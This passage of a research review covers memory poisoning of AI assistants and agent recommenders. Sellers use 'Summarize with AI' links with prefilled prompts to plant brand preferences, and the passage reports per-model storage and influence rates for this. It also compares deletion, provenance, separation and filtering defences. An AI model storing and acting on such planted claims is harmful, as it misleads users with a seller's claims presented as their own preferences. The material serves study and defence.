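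The prompts all came from real businesses, one of which sold security products. Most of the examples in the post are instructions to treat a site as an authority on some subject, such as event planning or cryptocurrency. The most aggressive ones added a full sales pitch, with product features, to the assistant's memory. A company needs little skill to do this, because free code and website plugins will make the buttons for it.

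The total of 31 companies is probably too low, because the buttons are mostly on websites and a review of email traffic would miss any link that nobody had emailed. Microsoft also didn't report how many AI-related links it reviewed, so the study doesn't show what share of such buttons try to change an assistant's memory.

### Attempts and results

Microsoft counted only attempts. Its post doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, how long the entries lasted or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation.

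Microsoft showed that an assistant can store planted content. It made a fictitious productivity website and clicked the site's summary button. The Decoder describes a screenshot in which the assistant's memory then contained an entry that treated the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

The site's praise of itself had become the user's preference, which is the loss of a claim's source that Zhan and colleagues measured. This loss may be harder to prevent here because the prompt arrives in the box where the user normally types. A system that labels claims by speaker could label the site's claim as the user's own statement and let the assistant act on it.

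Microsoft lists several protections for Copilot and its other AI services, including filters for known attack patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, memory settings that users can inspect, and continuous monitoring. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Separating outside content should help with hidden text on a web page, but probably less with a link that enters a prompt as if the user had written it. A filter for requests to remember a company would be more useful against such links, but it might also block a user who wants her assistant to remember a favourite shop.

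### One button, many separate memories

A personal assistant usually keeps a separate memory for each user. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people click brand N's button and half of their assistants store the line about trusting brand N. There are then 500 copies in 500 separate memories, and each copy came from that user's own click.

Taking the button down would stop new copies but leave the existing 500 in place. No more people would be affected unless those assistants passed the claim on in files or messages. In a recommender that rewrites item memories, by contrast, the claim can keep reaching people who never visited brand N's site, even after the seller has removed it. Microsoft's study is therefore evidence that one company can reach many users, but not that planted content spreads between users.

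### From a document to a later answer

Pulipaka and colleagues hid false memories in documents and measured the steps missing from Microsoft's count, mostly in simulated versions of the assistants. In 500 of their 700 cases, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, or how the assistant should talk to them. The other 200 were about actions such as handling files.

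Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect on later answers by putting false memories among harmless ones and starting a new conversation without the document. The table gives results, in percent, for preferences and similar memories. The last two columns cover only questions related to the false memory.

| Model | Stored when the model writes its own memory | Stored when a separate program writes it | Retrieved later | Affected the answer when retrieved |
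|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 90 | 83 |

For a model that writes its own memory, multiplying the first, third and fourth columns gives a rough chance that one document changes a later answer. This is about 39% for GPT-5.4, 50% for GPT-5.5, 40% for Claude and 66% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 stores nearly everything but often doesn't use it. Claude ends up almost level with it because it stores less but uses a larger share. The researchers' own calculation for the whole chain gave 41.0% to 73.9% across six models. On unrelated questions, at most 1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

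No separate result shows how often a planted brand came first in a list of products. The closest finding is that false memories with a commercial purpose were among the easiest to plant. The table combines these memories with other preferences and beliefs, so its last column is only a rough guide to shopping advice.

The high storage rates also depended on carefully tuned text. When the researchers instead put the false claim in a made-up user review at the end of the document, GPT-5.5 stored it in 4.2% of cases and Claude never did, but Gemini still stored it in 62.4%. A seller without special tools might therefore succeed more often than not with Gemini, but rarely, if ever, with the other two.

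How the assistant presents outside text also affects what the model stores. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. In another test, they marked the document as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. This cut storage from 99.8% to 4.6% with GPT-5.5, but only from 99.4% to 69.6% with GPT-5.4. These defences were for documents, and the researchers didn't test them on links with prefilled prompts.

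### Tests on the real products

The simulations copied each company's product as closely as possible, but some of the copied instructions came from leaks or guesswork, so the researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the real websites. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stored it in 22 of 25.

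These rates are higher than an attacker should expect, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in simulation. That probably explains why Claude did so much worse here than in the table. The reported results cover only storage, not later answers, and don't include the Gemini website. But they show that the simulated attacks can work on products with millions of users, much as Unit 42's travel assistant showed that attacks can work on a commercial platform that developers build on.

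*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) reports a controlled test on the personal agent OpenClaw. Planted opinions from social media led seven models to favour the attacker's chosen brand in 97% to 100% of answers, compared with 11% to 47% without an attack. The attack required the user to have first installed the attacker's add-on.

### What users can see and delete

Copilot users can open a list of saved memories, delete entries individually or all at once, or turn the feature off. The list is only useful to someone who can recognize a false entry. One sample entry in Microsoft's screenshot is that the user thinks Microsoft is the best company. A user who found that in her list would have to work out whether she had ever said it.

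ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. According to OpenAI's help pages, it keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details it draws from past chats can change over time. A planted line that becomes a saved memory therefore does not expire on its own. The table shows what remains after a user applies the main controls.

| Control in ChatGPT | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any saved memory that came from it |
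| Turning saved memories off | Stops ChatGPT from using them | Everything already saved |
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The original source |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information in the memory summary and switches memory off | Past chats |
| Temporary chat | Creates no new memories | Existing memories, which the chat may still use |

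The behavior in the first row could easily mislead a shopper. If she regretted clicking brand N's button, deleting the conversation would remove her record of what happened but not the memory it created.

A newer feature called Sources makes it easier to trace a recommendation. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026), a company blog post, dates its release to 5 May 2026 and claims that users can now see exactly which memories, chats, files and emails shaped an answer. OpenAI says only that sources may appear below a reply and may not include every factor. Even so, a shopper who saw a saved memory listed under a recommendation for brand N's earbuds could open that memory and delete it without searching through everything ChatGPT had stored.

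The memory summary also doesn't necessarily include every detail ChatGPT can draw on, according to AI Toolbox, a third-party site that checked OpenAI's help pages on 27 September 2026. Finding nothing false in the summary is therefore weak evidence that nothing false is in memory. The site also notes that some controls may not have reached every plan or region.

ChatGPT's Atlas browser can form memories from the pages a person visits. OpenAI says it deletes the page contents as soon as it has summarized them, and deletes the summaries within seven days. This protects privacy, but a preference that came from a buying guide could stay in the browser's memories after the text that explained it is gone. Users can view and archive these memories, and deleting their browsing history deletes the memories associated with it.

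### Later sightings and official responses

Later reports add examples but no larger total. In *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, the web-security company Reflectiz described two more businesses with such buttons, one selling software for managing website users' consent and the other selling security software. The security vendor put the same request on every page that compared its product with a competitor's, so people who clicked for a second opinion were asking their assistants to trust the vendor. Reflectiz says most prefilled links are harmless. It also says the effect of a planted memory lasts indefinitely, but it describes no test of this and sells a service that monitors websites for these links.

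Google scanned an archive of public web pages for a related problem, text that gives instructions to AI systems. SecurityWeek reported that the scan found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine optimization and some malicious attacks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. That figure covers many kinds of instructions in page text, so it can't show whether memory buttons have become more common.

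Assistant makers don't claim to have ended the problem. In April 2026, Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem of hidden instructions in outside content and then move on (Gavish, 2026). He was writing about Google's office software, not specifically about memory. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* still described planted memories as a threat to businesses (O'Flaherty, 2026).

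Official responses have been limited. When Microsoft's study appeared, CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) called the technique "currently legal". The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, lists the case in its public database of AI incidents as *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, but a listing carries no penalty. The entry's AI-generated summary gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

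The closest regulatory action was in China. In 2026, a consumer-rights programme on the state broadcaster CCTV exposed services that got fake brands into the answers of popular Chinese assistants, and the country's internet regulator began an enforcement campaign, according to *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026). The services placed material on the web for assistants to find. An assistant that searches afresh can no longer find such material once it is gone from the web, but a saved memory stays with each user until someone removes it.

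## Does deleting the planted entry or separating users' memories end its influence?

Deleting a planted entry ends its influence only if the system has written nothing else based on it. Otherwise, deleting everything derived from the entry also destroys genuine history. In one test, forgetting 1% of a conversation along with everything derived from it erased 73% of an agent's derived memories. Separating users' memories stops one shopper's agent from reading an entry planted in another's memory, but the same claim can still reach both shoppers through a product's memory or a public web page. Nearly all the evidence on deletion and separation comes from general agents, while the tests on recommenders cover source tracking and filters.

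### What remains after Ana's line is gone

Suppose Ana deletes the line "I trust brand N for audio" from her memory, but five other records already depend on it.

| Record | Location | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust brand N for audio" | Ana's user memory | Brand N's buying guide |
| "Buys audio gear for commuting and running, prefers N" | Ana's user memory | The planted line and Ana's own remarks |
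| Purchase of brand N's earbuds | Order history | A list that the planted line had reordered |
| "Values dependable brands, especially N" | Ana's user memory | The purchase and the planted line |
| "Suits runners who want a brand they can trust" | The earbuds' item memory | The purchase and Ana's description |
| "Looks for N when buying audio gear" | Ben's user memory | The earbuds' memory and Ben's own purchase |

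A search for the exact line would find none of the other five records, and nothing in Ben's account points to the buying guide. The purchase is the hardest record to deal with because it is accurate and the shop needs it for returns and accounts. The shop could stop treating the purchase as evidence of Ana's taste, but only if it knew that the planted line had influenced her.

Removing the source of a claim did little in AgentCF, where planted phrases stayed in users' descriptions for rounds after Hao and colleagues removed the probe user. Lin and colleagues describe a more direct test by Shang and colleagues, in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from work it had done with its earlier ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting every skill descended from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. This also assumed perfect knowledge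 of each skill's ancestry, which a shop wouldn't have.

Deleting a planted entry should work better when the system has derived little from it. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, editing the notes that contained a user's claim made agents rely on the claim less in later sessions. In MemoryDojo, most of the planted text that agents retrieved was the original entry, at least when the attacker had not optimized the text.

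Some recommenders keep another kind of copy. To save computation, KVUse stores the numbers that the language model computes while reading a user's profile and reuses them for later requests. Work on a different system found that decisions based on such stored numbers can differ from those based on a fresh reading of the same text, because the numbers carry information from the context in which the model computed them. A shop that edits Ana's profile would therefore have to discard the stored numbers too.

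A planted claim can also return from its source document. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) found that some models could no longer recall a stored instruction but rebuilt it from the original document, which they could still retrieve.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Suppose the claim entered Ana's memory in session 5 and the shop discovers it after session 40.

| Repair | What survives of the claim | Genuine history lost |
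|---|---|---|
| Delete the planted line | Everything the system wrote from it | Almost none |
| Delete the line and all its descendants | Any influence missing from the shop's records | True preferences that the system had merged with the claim |
| Roll back to the end of session 4 | Copies outside the restored memory, such as Ben's | Everything the system learned in 36 sessions |

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) presents Linera, which encrypts each memory with a key tied to the keys of its sources. Once a source is deleted, those keys can't be recreated, so every memory recorded as its descendant becomes unreadable, even to a thief who later steals the storage and the current keys. Linera was designed to protect privacy, but the same deletion would remove planted content. How many memories are deleted along with a source depends on how much text the model reads each time it writes a memory.

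Lin and colleagues report that, in ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote each memory from four turns.

A simple estimate explains the smaller figure. If each memory depends on $k$ turns and the system forgets a random share $f$ of all turns, the chance that a memory loses at least one source is

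$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $k = 4$, this is 3.9%. A loss of 73% would correspond to about 130 source turns per memory. A recommender that rewrites one description after every purchase could easily exceed that number, because each version inherits all the previous version's sources.

The agents' answers got worse as a result. On a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, the agent with session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and the agent with four-turn memories fell from 31.8 to 30.7. These scores were measured before the system rebuilt any memories from the remaining sources, and *Forget the Lineage* reports that rebuilding sharply reduces the loss. On this evidence, small, separate notes seem preferable, though a shop would have to store and search more of them.

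Rolling back requires a copy of the memory from before the claim arrived, but the shop doesn't have to trace which entries came from the claim. Choosing how much to restore is difficult. If the shop restores only Ana's memory, the claim remains in the earbuds' memory and in Ben's description. Restoring the earbuds' memory too would erase everything other buyers have contributed to it since the copy was made.

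An old copy can also bring back things Ana has deleted for her own reasons, such as a surprise gift. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

$$\text{restored memory} = P_t(M_{t_0})$$

where $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the earlier time $t_0$, and $P_t$ applies all the deletions and access rules in force at the current time $t$.

Some methods lose less. One method in the survey restores a clean state and replays the later steps without the planted text. Another traces which actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support, and recomputes the rest. It would keep the fact that Ana wants earbuds for running, because she said so herself. The second method improved recovery and reduced the resources it required, but some faults still recurred.

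Replay works less well for a recommender than for a task on a computer. Without the planted line, Ana would have seen different products and might have bought something else. The shop can recompute its notes about her, but it can't find out what she would have chosen.

### Recording what each entry came from

Deleting descendants requires a lineage record, which lists the entries that the model used to write each new one. Let $P(m)$ be the listed sources of entry $m$. The descendants of a planted entry $x$ are then

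$$D(x) = \{m : x \in P(m)\ \text{ or }\ P(m) \cap D(x) \neq \varnothing\}$$

This set contains every entry written from $x$ or from one of its descendants. In Ana's case, it would include Ben's description if the system kept records across user and item memories.

It is hard to decide what counts as a source of a memory entry. Linera lists everything available to the model while it was writing the entry, so it misses few sources but deletes many entries that the planted claim did not influence. *MemLineage* (2026) estimates which earlier entries influenced a new one. That should keep more genuine history, but Lin and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only while the important links score above a set threshold. Links to a claim that the model has paraphrased several times might score below it.

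MemLineage uses these records to stop harmful actions rather than to clean up afterwards. It cryptographically signs each entry's source information and passes the entry's trust label on to any entries derived from it. It then blocks a sensitive action if the agent's justification derives from an untrusted source. In a deterministic simulation of three workloads, it was the only defence tested that reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on all three, and it added less than a millisecond per memory operation. The researchers leave the problem of attackers who adapt their text to the defence for future work.

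*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a memory firewall against a form of authority collapse, in which a summary drops an instruction's source but keeps the part that triggers a harmful action. The platform, not the language model, stores each entry's source, trust level and rewriting history, and summarizing an entry cannot raise its authority. A separate check uses these records before the agent takes a risky action.

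Both defences block specific actions, as do the authority labels that Zhan and colleagues tested, but a ranking involves no such action. A shop could ignore every note derived, even indirectly, from an untrusted source, but then it would also ignore Ana's interest in running once the model had merged it with the seller's claim. Lin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in work by Karunanidhi, where stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but also exclude legitimate evidence.

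A trustworthy record of an entry's source doesn't make its content true. Sharma had a server sign every entry that arrived through the normal route and told the agent to ignore unsigned ones. This cut the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to 0%. But an ordinary user's entries carry valid signatures, as would a line that Ana's own agent wrote after reading the buying guide.

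The result was even less encouraging in the test on a recommender, where source tracking reduced the success rate of the *Visual Inception* attack from 82.3% to 79.8%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. The attacker had uploaded the image as any user might, so the record of its source was accurate and gave no reason for suspicion.

That experiment tested whether source records expose a bad entry, not whether they help find its descendants once someone has identified it, which is what a cleanup needs. Identifying a bad entry may require looking at its effects instead. The paper's own defence, CognitiveGuard, cleans images when users upload them, then reruns each recommendation without each retrieved memory to see how much the result changes. It cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% and added about 6.5 seconds per request, or 1.8 seconds when the reruns happened in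 parallel. A shop could occasionally run such checks on stored memories and trace the descendants of any entry that failed. But a memory of a user's genuine favourite brand would also change the results, so a large effect alone can't prove that an entry was planted.

### Keeping one user's entries away from another

Separation limits how many people a planted entry can reach before anyone finds it. Lin and colleagues describe *MemLeak* (2026), in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between simulated users to a pooled search that returned other people's entries. Each of three changes blocked this route:

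- Partitioning gives each user a separate store.
- An ownership filter restricts the search to entries labelled with the current user's name.
- An ownership check examines the search results and removes other people's entries before the model reads them.

The tests were about disclosure of private information, but planted content in a pooled store reaches other users in the same way. If a search for Ben can't return Ana's line, the line can't directly affect his recommendations.

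This works only for entries that have an owner. A pattern such as "runners prefer brand N's earbuds", drawn from hundreds of users' histories, has no single owner. Lin and colleagues say that such entries need a separate check on everything that contributed to them. A recommender that required permission from every contributor would share very little, and even if honest users all gave permission, that would not reveal a false claim.

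More flexible access rules don't remove this problem. Collaborative Memory, a design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, keeps a changing graph of which users and agents may access which resources. The graph can prevent Ben's agent from reading Ana's private notes, or revoke access the agent once had. But brand N's guide is public, so there is no reason for an access rule to block it.

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, use a simpler rule for several agents that serve the same person. An agent may see a memory if it owns it or if the memory is marked as shared, and any memory without a valid mark counts as private. When every memory was private, they found no exposures in 450 trials. They state that the guarantee covers who can see a memory, not whether its content is sound. The guarantee also depends on identifying the user correctly. During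 development, the system mixed up different people's memories when it used the agent's identifier instead of the user's.

Separation can also fail if one way of reading the memory doesn't check whether the reader is allowed to see an entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live service that divided a customer's agents into groups. An agent with low privileges could fetch another group's entry by its identifier, because the service checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeated attempts succeeded. Separately, search returned the other group's entry in about 44% of attempts. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) also found that a system called AgentMemory failed to keep users apart. A later report found that a filter was missing from its shared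 search function. A shop that relies on separation would therefore need to test every way of reading the memory.

### Does it help to name the owner?

A weaker form of separation keeps users' memories together but tells the model whose they are. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with login details from 99 simulated users and no attacker. When all the logins were in one store, the search returned another user's details for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Only partitioning the store removed this exposure.

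Agents rarely used the wrong login in normal operation. In a stress test, the user's own login was missing and a single login from another person appeared as the user's record. Each of the seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Adding the user's own login beside the wrong one cut the number of runs with this error from 31 to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.

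Naming the owner in every note also worked well. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named their owners, misuse fell from 92 runs to one. A label at the end of the line was less reliable, and Claude Sonnet 5 still used the wrong account in 28 of 35 runs that had one. When the memory contained no errors, naming owners led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

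For shoppers, the closest equivalent would be a note such as "Ana, in an earlier session, said she trusts brand N". Naming Ana would give Ben's agent a reason to disregard the note, but the agent might still use it because Ana's taste, unlike her login, could be a reasonable guide to Ben's. ShareMem found that agents sometimes applied other people's preferences even when labels named the source.

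Rewriting creates a more serious problem because when the system copies Ana's claim from the earbuds' memory into Ben's description, it records the preference as Ben's own. A study by So and colleagues found that most of the misuse returned when the owner was recorded wrongly. Owner labels could therefore help while the claim is still in Ana's entry, but after the rewrite they might make Ben's agent trust the claim more.

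### What separation leaves open

AgentCF already gives each user a separate memory, but the probe user's claim still spread through the products' memories, which users share. Instead of freezing the product memories, a shop could keep a separate version of each one for every user. However, each user's versions would contain hardly any information about most items, since few shoppers buy the same product repeatedly.

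Completely separating users' memories doesn't stop brand N's guide from planting a copy of the claim in the memory of each reader's agent, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons can. Each copy belongs to the user whose agent stored it, so a rule against reading other users' memories doesn't apply.

Separating users' memories mainly hurts new users, who gain most from shared memories. The login experiment suggests that new users may also be the most exposed to a stray entry, since agents mostly used a wrong login when the user had no login on record.

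Sharing memories only among the agents that serve one person avoids much of this conflict. When Lum and Zhang let an assistant use what a person's other agents had learned, its score for using that person's profile rose from 1.05 to 4.69 out of 5 with GPT-4o. Sharing accounts for only part of this gain, because the comparison system, which kept each agent's memories private, also lacked Lum and Zhang's method of retrieving and presenting memories. A planted line could still spread from Ana's shopping agent to her travel agent, but it would need another route to reach Ben.

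### Filters tested against VirusCascade

A shop that wants to keep shared item memories could instead try to filter the claim out before it influences anyone. Hao and colleagues tested four defences against their attack on CD recommendations. ONION removes words that look out of place, and Fraudar searches for suspicious groups of accounts. TrustRAG filters out retrieved text that seems manipulated. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning drawn from related memories and treats disagreement as a warning.

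The table gives the exposure rate E@20 in percent.

| Defence | AgentCF | AgentSEQ | AgentRAG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 46.1 |
| Fraudar | 30.3 | 42.4 | 23.2 | 32.0 |
| A-MemGuard | 20.2 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ONION | 25.6 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| TrustRAG | 15.1 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 13.8 |

TrustRAG had the strongest effect, leaving exposure at 13.8%, below the 20% that a random ranking would give. Some of that exposure may still be due to VirusCascade, because the promoted CD was obscure. With no defence, fake accounts that bought random products had got it into the top 20 for only about 8% of users. A version of TrustRAG adapted for images did less well against the attack in *Visual Inception*, which still succeeded in 48.7% of cases.

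Fraudar's weak result on AgentCF and AgentSEQ is understandable because the attack used only five accounts with at most six purchases each. Finding those accounts later would not end the attack's influence, since their purchases would already have changed the products' memories.

It is hard to tell from the tests how much the defences worsen recommendations. Averaged over the three systems, the correct CD reached the top 20 for 26.0% of users with no defence and no attack. With TrustRAG, the figure was 38.0% without an attack and 35.7% under attack. A filter alone is unlikely to improve recommendations that much, so the defended versions probably differed in other ways. Hao and colleagues warn against comparing results across defences, because each one changes how the recommender works. The drop from 46.1% to 13.8% may therefore be partly due to the changed recommender and not the removal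 of planted content.
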